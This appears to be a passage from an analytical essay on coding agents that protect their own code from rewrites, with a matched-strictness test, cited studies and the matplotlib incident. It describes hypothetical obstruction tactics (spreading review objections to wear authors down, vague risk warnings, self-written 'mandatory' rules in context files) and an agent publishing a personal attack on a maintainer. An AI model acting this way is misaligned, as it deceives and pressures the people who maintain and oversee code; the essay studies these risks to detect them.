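The port changed Bun's language but deliberately kept its design. Agents translated each Zig file into a matching Rust file, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new code. If an agent translated `PriceContext` the same way, every line would be new, but the discount would still be seven files away. A reward that counted surviving lines would be zero, even though the next maintainer would face the same difficulties.

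People also understood a great deal about Bun. Sumner had written the first version himself. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, tried the method on three files first, and read much of the result alongside the original. So the port isn't evidence that a team can replace code nobody understands.

Replacing `PriceContext` with something simpler is harder to delegate, because somebody has to decide which of its behaviours to keep. The old code shows that the discount comes before the rounding, but not whether a customer's contract requires that order or the agent that wrote the code happened to list the stages that way. If the agent replacing it isn't sure, it can preserve every behaviour, but then much of the complexity stays.

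In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende Rahien imagines somebody who spends a week with an agent adjusting a system until it behaves exactly as required. Six months later, another agent rewrites that part from scratch and loses the decisions made that week, which he considers far more valuable than the code. Even if a model wrote the old version, people have since reviewed it, tested it and used it under real conditions. The new version has "no validated quality yet", so somebody must do all that checking again. Callers also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised (Hyrum's law), so the old code may be the only record of what they need.

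Rahien and Sumner disagree about whether agents can review other agents' code. Rahien calls having one agent write code and another review it "a short trip to madness", because somebody still has to state exactly what the system should do. Sumner assigned at least two reviewing agents to each agent that wrote code, and they caught real bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But Bun's Zig code and tests together supplied the definition of correct behaviour that Rahien says is missing, so the reviewers could look for departures from it. A new design may have no such definition.

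Even Bun's tests were incomplete. The port passed all of them but introduced 19 known regressions, which have since been fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of a much larger one. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit.

A team with poor tests can run the old and new versions on past orders and compare the results, but this can miss rare cases. If a pricing rule affects one order in 2,000, there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 1,000 orders includes none that the rule affects. A larger sample helps, but some rules may not have applied to any order yet.

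### What cheap rewriting changes

Easier rewriting reduces the work of writing new code the most, followed by the work of updating callers and tracing calls through layers of wrappers. It also makes people more willing to attempt a rewrite. Sumner had ruled out a year without improvements for users and planned to keep using Zig under stricter coding rules, until he realised he could test a rewrite in a week.

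Getting approval is still difficult for anyone who doesn't control the project. Sumner could merge a change that added a million lines because he ran the project. An outside contributor who proposed a new `pricing` would have to persuade somebody else to trust it. Deciding which behaviour is intentional may also be no quicker than before, because the answer may be in a contract or a colleague's memory.

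In the first example, replacing `pricing` took twelve days and would have saved ten. Four of the twelve days were due to its function and eight to how the agent had built it. Suppose three of the four days go on writing code and one on checking the result, while five of the eight go on tracing layers and three on finding out which oddities customers rely on. If agents cut the writing and tracing by 90%, the total falls to 0.3 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.8 days, and the rewrite is worth doing. Three of those days still go on establishing what the old code was supposed to do. In such a project, an agent could protect its code almost as well as before by leaving the intended behaviour unclear, but extra wrappers would add very little protection.

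## Review comments that discourage competing changes

A finished rewrite of `pricing` still needs approval, and the reviewer may be the agent that wrote the old version. Coding agents already review pull requests, including their own, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues note in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). An agent uses review to protect its code if it demands more of a competing change than of a similar change to somebody else's code. The extra demands add to *x*, the unnecessary part of the replacement effort.

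### What a reviewing agent can do

On GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a pull request, approve it or request changes. A comment leaves the decision to others, though the author usually has to answer it. A request for changes can block the merge, depending on the project's settings. A project can also name owners for particular files and require an owner's approval before merging any change to them.

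Maintainers might make the agent's account an owner of `pricing` because it wrote the module and replies within minutes. The agent could then hold up the whole-cents rewrite by withholding approval. Somebody with enough authority could overrule it, but they would have to disagree with the reviewer that seems to know the code best. If the agent also readily approves small patches to `pricing` but resists every rewrite, developers will learn to submit patches instead.

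Some obstructive comments ask for more proof than the change warrants. The agent might request a written migration plan for a module with two callers, or benchmarks for all six modules even though the whole-cents rewrite isn't supposed to make anything faster. The developer could meet each of these responsible-sounding requests, but doing so may take longer than the rewrite did.

A vague worry about compatibility takes less effort to write than a specific one and is harder to answer. "This could break downstream consumers" doesn't identify a consumer, so the developer can't fix the problem or show that it doesn't exist. The worry is also always somewhat plausible, because somebody may depend on any observable behaviour (Hyrum's law).

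An agent reviewing a rewrite of its code can wear the author down by raising minor objections a few at a time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she gives up after each round of comments. She abandons the rewrite 27% of the time if the agent raises all its objections in three rounds, and 61% of the time if it spreads the same objections over nine.

The agent can also appeal to a convention that it introduced itself. It might object that "this project stores money as decimals" and cite a context file, when it added that rule to the file on the day it wrote `pricing`. Anyone who checked the file's history would see this.

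### A fair comment and an unfair one

Suppose the rewrite also changes how `orders` stores totals in a file that `reports` reads. A fair comment would be: "`reports` reads this file, so an order for 3.25 will show up as 325. Please convert the amount in `reports` and add a test." An unfair one would be: "Changing how we represent money is risky. Please benchmark every module and show that nothing relies on the current format."

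The fair comment describes a failure that anyone can reproduce and explains how to resolve it. If the developer runs `reports` and gets 3.25, everybody can see that the objection was mistaken. The unfair comment requires her to prove that no dependency exists anywhere, and she can't tell when she has done enough. Neither tone nor the amount of work distinguishes the two, since both are polite and a fair comment may uncover a week of work.

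A nervous reviewer might write even the unfair comment about any change that involves money, so it may have nothing to do with protecting the agent's code.

### The matched-strictness test

One way to test whether a reviewer protects its own code is to compare how strictly it reviews changes that replace that code and similar changes that replace other people's code. The changes should match in size, purpose, number of callers affected and the author's experience. Strictness could be measured by the number of revisions the reviewer requests per change, the number of review rounds, or the share of changes it blocks.

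The agent's modules may be harder to replace safely than other modules, which would justify stricter reviews. A second reviewer who looks at the same changes helps to allow for this. With invented numbers:

| Reviewer | Requests per change replacing the agent's code | Requests per matched change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Another reviewer | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both reviewers ask for more when a change replaces the agent's code, so one of the agent's 2.5 extra requests probably reflects the code. The agent may make the other 1.5 to protect its code, or because it knows of pitfalls in its module that the second reviewer misses. Maintainers can check whether the extra requests caught real bugs, which would mean the strictness was useful.

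A single comment can't show that a reviewer is protecting its own code. For example, an unbiased reviewer might ask for benchmarks on 20% of changes, and a protective one on 40% of the changes that replace its code. If 1% of reviewers are protective, one request for benchmarks on such a change raises the probability that the reviewer is protective from 1% to only about 2%. But 40 requests on a hundred changes that replace its code, against 20 on a hundred other changes, would be unlikely to be chance. Few projects have a hundred rewrites of one agent's modules, so a company whose agent works in thousands of repositories can run this test much more easily than a single maintainer can.

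Models also raise many mistaken objections without favouring anyone. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared models' verdicts on short functions with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight models tested, all now old, wrongly rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. Models sometimes rejected correct code for being inefficient, though they were asked only whether it worked. A reviewer like that would often obstruct good changes of every kind, including a good rewrite of `pricing`.

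### Pushback from human reviewers

*Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) is a Google study of human reviewers who seem to ask too much. It defines pushback as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. The researchers interviewed 14 developers, then invited 2,500 to take a survey, and 1,317 completed the first part. They also used Google's logs to flag reviews that were in roughly the top tenth on any of three measures: at least nine batches of comments, more than 48 minutes spent by reviewers, or more than 112 minutes spent by the change's author after asking for review.

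Pushback was rare. After adjusting for how they had chosen the reviews, Egelman and colleagues estimated that 2% of code authors felt the reviewer had asked for more change than necessary and 5% felt that approval had taken too long. But 49% of authors reported at least one of five negative feelings when a review exceeded all three thresholds, compared with 7% when it exceeded none.

The number of review rounds mattered more than the time spent. Reviews that took the reviewer and author a lot of time but few rounds were not detectably more likely to cause these feelings than unflagged reviews. Authors apparently accept thorough criticism if it comes all at once, which fits the idea that objections are more discouraging when a reviewer spreads them out.

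Developers also volunteered 210 reviews that they considered problematic. They complained of excessive nitpicking in 57 of them and confrontational comments in 45, and several objected to unexplained requests. One survey respondent wrote, "Code owners use their privilege to force making unnecessary change."

These measures are better for finding reviews to read than for judging them. In the survey sample, each negative feeling occurred in only 6% to 11% of flagged reviews. However, developers who had taken no part in a review recognised pushback in much the same circumstances as the code's authors did, so if the whole-cents developer suspects the agent is obstructing her, she can reasonably ask a colleague to read the thread.

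Google's figures may understate what an agent could do. A human reviewer who puts a change through nine rounds of review has to spend time on each one, while an agent can write another round of comments in seconds. On the other hand, the developer can have her own agent write the replies, and she may take criticism from a program less personally.

A later Google study resembles the matched-strictness test. It analysed more than two million reviews and adjusted for factors such as the size of the change and the author's seniority. Murphy-Hill reports in *Using research to make code review more equitable* (2022) that pushback varied with the author's demographics, and that the excess pushback took up roughly 1,000 hours of engineers' time a day. The study couldn't fully adjust for code quality, which would be a problem for any comparison of real reviews.

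Google also asked 300 developers to review code without seeing the author's name at the top. According to Murphy-Hill, review times and quality appeared unchanged, so hiding names seems to do little harm. But it wouldn't stop an agent from protecting `pricing`, because the diff would still show which code the change deletes.

### Whether models prefer their own code

An agent might judge rewrites of its code harshly without planning to block them, simply because it prefers code that resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgments of their quality and counts only the difference as bias.

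Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether models prefer their own code. They showed a model two solutions to a short Python problem, one of them its own, without saying who had written either, and asked which was better. The model that wrote the other solution and a third model then judged the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and the third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose Claude's solution 64% and 63% of the time. The gap of about 11 points remained when Barkhordar and Thapa counted only the problems where both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

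Claude's preference for its own solutions was the only clear case of self-preference among the four pairs of models the researchers tested. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the other model's solution in every pair it judged. Claude's preference disappeared when they removed comments and other documentation and standardised variable names. Claude had apparently been favouring documentation, which its own solutions nearly always contained. When it judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's and only one solution had documentation, it chose the documented one 76% of the time.

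A reviewer's preference for documentation could still protect old code. If `pricing` has long explanations above every function and the rewrite has few, a reviewer with Claude Haiku's taste would lean towards the old version. It would do the same if a person had written `pricing`, so the matched-strictness test would show no difference as long as the matched modules were equally well documented.

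The models were also poor at recognising their own code. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed them a single solution and asked whether they had written it, their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 never said yes. But most of the models were small or fast, and the solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines. An agent reviewing a real repository also has less need to recognise its own style, since the project's history may name the author. Models might also learn to recognise their code through training, because a simple trained program could still pick out GPT-5's solution from a pair at least 93% of the time after the clean-up.

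Khullar and colleagues studied a different bias. They presented the same work to a model either as something it had produced earlier in the conversation or as something a user had sent. Models tended to rate the work more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output, particularly if it was faulty. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

An agent that reviews a pull request in the same session where it wrote the code is therefore likely to be too lenient, which helps bad code get merged. A competing change usually arrives much later, when the old `pricing` module is just another file the agent opens, so this bias should have less influence. Neither experiment had a model review a replacement for its own merged code, which is the case that matters most here.

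### Bias or strategy

A bias depends on how the code looks or where it appears in the conversation, while a strategy would depend on what the agent stands to gain. Khullar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their result and scheming, in which models deliberately cover for one another. They think the two are unlikely to have the same causes, though they can have similar consequences.

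Experiments could distinguish a reviewing agent's preference for well-documented code from a strategy of protecting its own code. Removing the documentation from both versions of `pricing` should eliminate the preference but not affect the strategy, as long as the project's history still identifies the agent as the author of the old version. Changing the history to name another author should weaken the strategy but not affect the preference. Comparing agents trained with and without a survival reward would show whether the reward causes the extra strictness, but not whether the agent plans it or has only learned a habit.

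### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a maintainer over a code change, though it was trying to get its own code into the project and had no merged code to defend. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, volunteers on matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. His first post on the incident, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. In response, matplotlib had begun requiring any new code to involve a person who understands the change.

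The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act on the internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it opened pull request 31132, a small performance improvement, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he had set the task aside for new programmers. Describing it and measuring the possible speed-up had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

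The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding his territory. Before writing it, the agent had looked through his contributions to the project and searched for personal information about him. Some details in the article were invented. The agent posted a link to the article on the closed pull request with the message "Judge the code, not the coder." It later published an apology.

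The article didn't get the code merged. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would have rejected the code anyway. But this kind of pressure can still win over bystanders. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its article.

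In this incident, an agent pressed a maintainer to accept its code, whether or not a person told it to, but it didn't obstruct a competing change. Shambaugh was reviewing the agent's code, so he could end the matter by closing the request. An agent that reviewed changes to its own merged code would be in a stronger position, because the old code stays if nobody acts. It could keep its code in place with a few reasonable-sounding requests, and would have little need for a public attack that drew attention to it.

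It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. According to Shambaugh's later post, its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and blog about its work, and then mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in the operator's statement contradict this denial, but they are probably missing a "not".

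The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when right and to push back when necessary. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared. The behaviour may therefore have come from a person's instructions, the agent's own edits, or both. Any of these would explain the article without the agent having been rewarded for code that survives.

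Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. His main evidence is the activity log he published, in which the account was active day and night for 59 hours and the article appeared eight hours in. Willison found it plausible that an OpenClaw agent would do this unprompted, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is also trivial. The AI Incident Database (2026) uses "allegedly" in its title for the case.

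In the Casualty Actuarial Society's later interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said somebody could have steered the agent part of the time, but clearly not the whole time. The log is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whose idea the article was.

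## Documentation and instructions that steer later maintainers

Text in the repository stays there for everyone who works on the project later, while a review comment affects only the change under review. Such text may stop a developer from even proposing a rewrite.

Five kinds of text guide later work. A code comment sits beside the lines it describes, so both people and agents see it when they edit those lines. A README introduces the project, mainly to people. A design decision record briefly records a choice, the alternatives and the reasons, for anyone who later considers reversing that choice. A migration guide lists the steps a person or agent follows to move from one module or version to another. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is for coding agents, whose software loads it at the start of every session.

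An agent steers maintainers if it writes text that makes replacing its code look riskier, less permitted or less necessary than the facts support. Such text changes what people expect but, unlike brittle tests or extra wrappers, doesn't add work.

Suppose again that replacing `pricing` takes four days and would save anything from 0 to 10 days. The developer also expects a 5% chance of a failure that would take up another ten days, which adds half a day on average, so she keeps the module 45% of the time. If a warning raises her estimate of that chance to 40% when the actual risk hasn't changed, the expected time rises to eight days and she keeps the module 80% of the time.

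### How text can discourage a rewrite

The simplest way for an agent to steer later maintainers away from its code is to add a warning without a reason. A comment such as "CRITICAL: do not modify" above a rounding function makes a rewrite look dangerous without identifying what could go wrong. Projects do need some warnings against editing, for example on generated files that the next build will overwrite, but whoever writes them can include the reason in a few words.

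An agent can make replacing its module look forbidden by declaring the module the only allowed way to do a task. For example, it might write "All amounts must go through `PriceContext`", where `PriceContext` is the central object in its overcomplicated `pricing` module. A developer who proposes something simpler then seems to be breaking a project rule, even though the agent wrote both the rule and the module. Many similar rules are sensible, such as requiring every database query to go through one layer that checks permissions, because a single query that skips it could expose private data.

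A decision record can make a replacement look unnecessary by omitting the alternatives. If the record for `pricing` consists only of "We store money as decimal fractions because customers see prices that way", a developer reading it can't tell whether the agent considered whole cents. If the agent had also recorded that whole cents would prevent rounding errors but that `reports` couldn't read them at the time, the developer could check whether `reports` still can't.

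A guide can also steer maintainers by what it leaves out. The agent might write ten pages on how to add stages to `PriceContext` and nothing on how to remove the module. Every sentence could be accurate, and each developer who followed the guide would still add more code that depends on the module. The omission is weak evidence against the agent, though, since most people who write a guide to a module are thinking about how to use it.

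### Two notes about PriceContext

Compare the agent's rule, "All amounts must go through `PriceContext`", with this note:

"`billing` must round amounts with `PriceContext` because our accounting software rejects more than two decimal places (`test_accounting_import` shows this). Once we store whole cents, we won't need `PriceContext`. To remove it, send the cents from `billing` directly, run that test, and delete the `price_context` folder."

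The note covers only the amounts that `billing` sends to the accounting software, while the rule covers every amount in the project. The developer can run the test to see whether the software still rejects long decimals. She also learns from the note that her rewrite would make `PriceContext` unnecessary, and she has a first list of the steps for removing it. The rule gives her none of this information, and she may conclude from it that her rewrite isn't allowed.

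### A reason that somebody can check

A legitimate warning gives a reason that the reader can check, for example by running a test, searching for callers or reading a contract, and the result could show that the warning is wrong or out of date. A reader can check "`notify` and `reports` call this function" by searching the code, but no result would contradict "This code is delicate", so that warning isn't legitimate.

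The reason must also justify the full scope of the warning. The accounting software's limit is a good reason to round the amounts that `billing` sends, but it doesn't justify routing every amount in the project through one object. An agent could defend a broad rule with a true reason that supports only a small part of it, and a reader who checked only whether the reason was true would miss the problem. Inventing a reason is riskier for the agent, because a single test run can expose it.

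Checking whether a warning gives a reason helps a maintainer decide how much weight it deserves, but it is a poor way to catch an agent that is trying to steer maintainers. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) used language models to classify 341,852 statements from context files and estimated that 74.0% of the directives gave no reason. Suppose honest authors omit the reason at that rate and steering agents always omit it. If 1% of directives are attempts at steering, a directive without a reason still has only about a 1.3% chance of being one.

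### Chesterton's fence

Demanding a reason for a "do not modify" warning can also be dangerous, because the warning can be right even when nobody knows why. G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence and wants to clear it away. In the passage quoted by Farnam Street, a more intelligent reformer refuses to allow this until the first can explain what the fence is for. Atomic Object's *Chesterton's Fence and Writing Code Comments* applies the idea to puzzling old code, which may solve a problem that even the people who wrote it have forgotten.

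Suppose `pricing` raises any total below 0.50 to 0.50, and the only comment is "do not remove". Perhaps the payment company once rejected tiny payments and suspended the shop's account, but without that explanation the minimum looks like a bug that overcharges customers. A developer who doesn't know the reason should still be able to remove the minimum after investigating it. She can look up when the line appeared and which problem people were discussing at the time, then send a payment of 0.10 to the company's test system. If the system rejects it, she has found the reason and can write it down. If the payment succeeds, there may still be another reason, so she might remove the minimum for a few customers first and watch for failures.

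Chesterton's argument is also weaker for code written by agents. Farnam Street advises caution because fences are "built by people who planned them" and expected them to benefit someone, but a model may add a layer or a limit only because similar code often has one.

A team can also reasonably treat warnings differently by age, requiring a reason for every new one but investigating old ones before deleting them. People can easily forget a reason over ten years, but an agent that wrote a warning last month could have recorded its reason in the same session. If the team treated new unexplained warnings like old ones, an agent could protect its code by never explaining its warnings.

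### Outdated and false comments

Even a good reason for keeping code can stop applying. *Wait For It* (Maipradit et al., 2019) describes "on-hold" comments, in which a programmer explains that some unsatisfactory code must stay until a particular event, such as a fix elsewhere. People don't always remove these comments after the event. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) gives an example of a comment that was waiting for issue 6223 to close, although the issue had already closed. Stating when a warning lapses therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will remove it, but if the author gives an issue number, a program can flag the comment as soon as that issue closes.

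Outdated comments have misled people. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) reviews earlier work in which Tan and colleagues found two outdated comments in Mozilla's code that had caused bugs in later versions. Fluri and colleagues also linked how programmers updated comments in three large projects to the number of later bugs. These case studies and correlations show that the harm is real, but they don't measure how often a false comment would stop somebody from replacing a module.

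False comments can mislead a language model even when the code contradicts them. *CodeCrash* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short function that collects items into a dictionary, with false comments that described the step adding the items as having no effect. The model worked through the code and reached the correct result, but then gave an answer based on the comments. This is one example from a model that is now old, so it doesn't show that current agents are prone to the same failure.

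Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment in *Talking to Itself While Coding*. They inserted comments by stronger models into the code that weaker models were about to write. Comments from working solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2%, while comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. The models were solving self-contained programming problems, so comments may have less effect in a large repository.

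An agent can produce this effect without lying. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generated from buggy code can mislead models trying to fix it, because the comments reinforce the wrong behaviour. If `pricing` rounds at the wrong point and the agent documents this as "rounds each line before adding, as required", a later agent has a reason to preserve the mistake.

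### What context files contain and who writes them

A sentence in a context file reaches every agent that starts work in the repository, while a comment influences only whoever opens the file it is in. If later agents write twenty features that handle money, and 60% of those features follow the rule about `PriceContext`, the module gains twelve callers that its author did not have to write.

Context files are now common. Zarzycki found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Most of the rules concern ordinary matters such as code style, building and testing. About four-fifths of the projects with these files mark at least one rule as mandatory, and nearly as many prohibit something. Only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence for any rule.

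Rules about design are common as well. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes that study, reports that 67.7% of the files covered architecture and 14.5% covered security. A rule that made `PriceContext` compulsory would therefore not look unusual.

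Agents already write some of these instructions. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of projects' instructions began in a commit signed by an agent, and 41.7% had at least one such commit in their history. The true shares are probably higher, because some tools leave no signature and some projects forbid it. But a signature doesn't show which sentences the agent wrote, and a person may have dictated them. Agents can therefore write rules for their successors, but these figures don't show whether they favour their own modules when they do.

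### Whether agents obey

Voria and colleagues measured how often coding agents follow instructions in context files from real projects. They turned instructions into small programs that check whether a commit complies, then ran them on commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Of the 2,053 instructions they could evaluate, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

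These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and when Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 67 implemented the instruction correctly. Agents may also comply by coincidence. In *TellOnce* (2026), agents satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences with no rules and 55.0% with the complete list, so more than half of the apparent compliance might occur without the rules, at least for everyday preferences. Few agents would invent `PriceContext` without being told to, so that rule could change their behavior more.

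The wording of an instruction also matters, though in a way that is inconvenient for anyone who wants agents to be given reasons. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the context files of 86 tasks, requiring agents to put a particular comment in every Python function they added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. Some versions of the rule gave a reason, which was that an auditing system used the comment.

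| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct command with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a function, ..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a function without ..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

Giving a reason for the rule made no real difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's and raised that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never followed the rule in any form. Someone who only wants a rule followed therefore has no consistent incentive to explain it. The explanation mainly helps later maintainers decide whether to delete the rule.

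The results for prohibitions suggest that "Use `PriceContext` for every amount" might steer agents better than "Never calculate prices outside `PriceContext`". But Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each kind, and their prohibition was an awkward double negative. A plain prohibition such as "do not edit this file" might work much better.

### Rules against existing code

Following a written rule sometimes requires an agent to depart from the code around it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small web service whose existing functions handled some detail the same way, such as returning an identifier as a number. Agents were asked to add a function, and in some trials they were also given a written rule that required the other way and took precedence over existing code. Without guidance, the agents never used the other way in 60 trials.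 With the rule, they wrote working code that followed it in 59 of 60. In four open-source repositories, putting such a rule in the context file raised the number of successful trials from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

These rates are much higher than the 59.8% in real projects, probably because each trial had one prominent rule that applied directly to the task. Voria and colleagues found an average of 24 candidate instructions per context file, many of them unrelated to the task.

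The experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that a single sentence could spread `PriceContext` into parts of the order service that have always handled money differently. It also suggests that if a maintainer replaced that sentence with "New code must not use `PriceContext`, even where existing code does", most later agents would probably comply, although the callers that agents had already added would remain. Steering through a context file is therefore easy to attempt, and easy to reverse as long as somebody reads the file and has the authority to change it.

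### Whether context files help

The measured benefit of context files to agents' work is small so far, so it gives maintainers little reason to leave the files alone. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from projects without them. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while files that the agents generated lowered it by 2% on the first set and 0.5% on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the average cost per task by 23% on the first set and 20% on the second.

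*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found that context files had no measurable effect on whether Claude Code or Codex solved real tasks, but the experiment used only 17 tasks and could have missed a moderate effect. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents usually lacked programming skill rather than knowledge of the repository.

The instructions did change how the agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Some of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv are the ones that need it. In one project in Khatri's experiment, the context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task, compared with 3.7 without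 it, and finished sooner. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it rests on a handful of tasks. The warning is a good example of a checkable reason, since anyone can time the tests.

Agents can follow an instruction file closely without solving more tasks, so a rule isn't necessarily useful just because agents obey it.

None of these studies tested whether agents write instructions that favour their own code, or whether such instructions keep that code in place. Researchers could easily test the second question by asking agents to eliminate the rounding errors in the order service, using three versions of its context file. One would not mention `PriceContext`, another would contain the bare rule, and the third would contain the note with the reason, the lapse condition and the removal steps. If agents given the bare rule proposed replacing `PriceContext` much less often than agents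 given the note, the unexplained rule would be keeping it in place. To find out whether agents write such rules themselves, researchers could ask them to document two similar modules, one their own and one by somebody else, and compare how many unsupported warnings they wrote for each.

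## What code reviewers would notice

Reviewers can object to a design before it enters the project, when changing it is still easy. To object to one of the five tactics, a reviewer needs information that reveals the problem and enough time and interest to examine it. No study has put these tactics into pull requests and counted the objections, so we can only use what reviewers usually comment on to infer whether they would notice the tactics.

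### One diff at a time

Suppose the `pricing` module of the order service gained its four callers over a year, through four pull requests. `orders` and `billing` imported it to calculate prices, `reports` to format dates, and `notify` to retry failed network requests. Each diff contains one new import and a few lines that use it. The reviewer of the `notify` change sees that its author reused a working helper instead of writing another, which is what reviewers normally ask for. She would have to look up the other three changes, which other people may have approved months earlier, to see that most of the project now relies on `pricing`, partly for jobs unrelated to prices.

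A diff doesn't show how much a new dependency matters. The line that made `pricing` import `orders` created four new pairs of dependent modules, but it would have created only two if `reports` and `notify` hadn't been using `pricing`. The diff would be the same in both cases because the code that uses `pricing` is in files the change doesn't touch.

Reviewers sometimes refer to code outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) compared the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests with the code already in each repository. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named an existing item outside the change, such as a function or file. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern.

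Looking beyond the diff doesn't always make a reviewer more wary of dependencies. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent changed some documentation and the reviewer suggested highlighting a function already in the project. Advice like this is usually good, but it leads more people to rely on existing code.

Comments about the overall design are rarer still. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) examined two projects in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. Only 502 of 21,274 review comments (2.4%) were about signs that the code was drifting from its intended structure, probably because reviewers usually focus on the submitted code and may not know the wider design well. Even when a change significantly alters how modules fit together, developers discuss the effect on the architecture only about a third of the time, according to earlier work that Farrag reviews.

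### What human reviewers find

These low figures may seem to conflict with the well-known result that most review findings concern maintainability. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied nine code reviews at a company, which produced 388 findings, and 23 by groups of students, which produced 371. About 75% of the findings concerned how easy the code was to understand or change and didn't affect what the software visibly did. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

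At the company, 55% of the maintainability findings concerned the code's structure rather than its documentation or layout. Reviewers could often spot badly organised code just by reading it. But they probably needed to know the project well to recognise that a different approach would be better, for example because a suitable function already existed.

The 75% is a share of the problems reviewers found, so it doesn't measure how many they missed. If a change contains 40 maintainability problems and two bugs, and reviewers find six of the maintainability problems and both bugs, 75% of their findings concern maintainability even though they missed 34 such problems. The company's reviews were also unusually thorough by current standards. Reviewers read the code in advance and then met, usually for 30 to 90 minutes. Bacchelli and Bird, who studied code review at Microsoft, describe modern review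 as less formal and more lightweight than the inspections of the 1970s and 1980s.

Reviewers pay less attention to tests than to the code they check. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 300,000 reviews from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, three large open-source projects. When a change included both production and test files and received at least one comment, reviewers commented on 43% of the production files and 29% of the test files. The odds of a comment were 1.90 times as high for a production file, even though test files were no less likely to have defects later.

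When a change contained only test files, reviewers commented on 48% of the files, slightly more than the 44% for changes with only production files. This suggests that reviewers give tests less attention mainly when they have production code to review at the same time.

Some reviewers also object to tests that check implementation details, which makes the tests brittle. Spadini and colleagues classified 600 comments on test files and found that 35% suggested improvements, and 40% of those concerned testing practices such as the use of mocks. One reviewer wrote, "I wouldn't do this test. That's an implementation detail." The same objection would apply to the test that checks that `pricing` calls its rounding helper twice.

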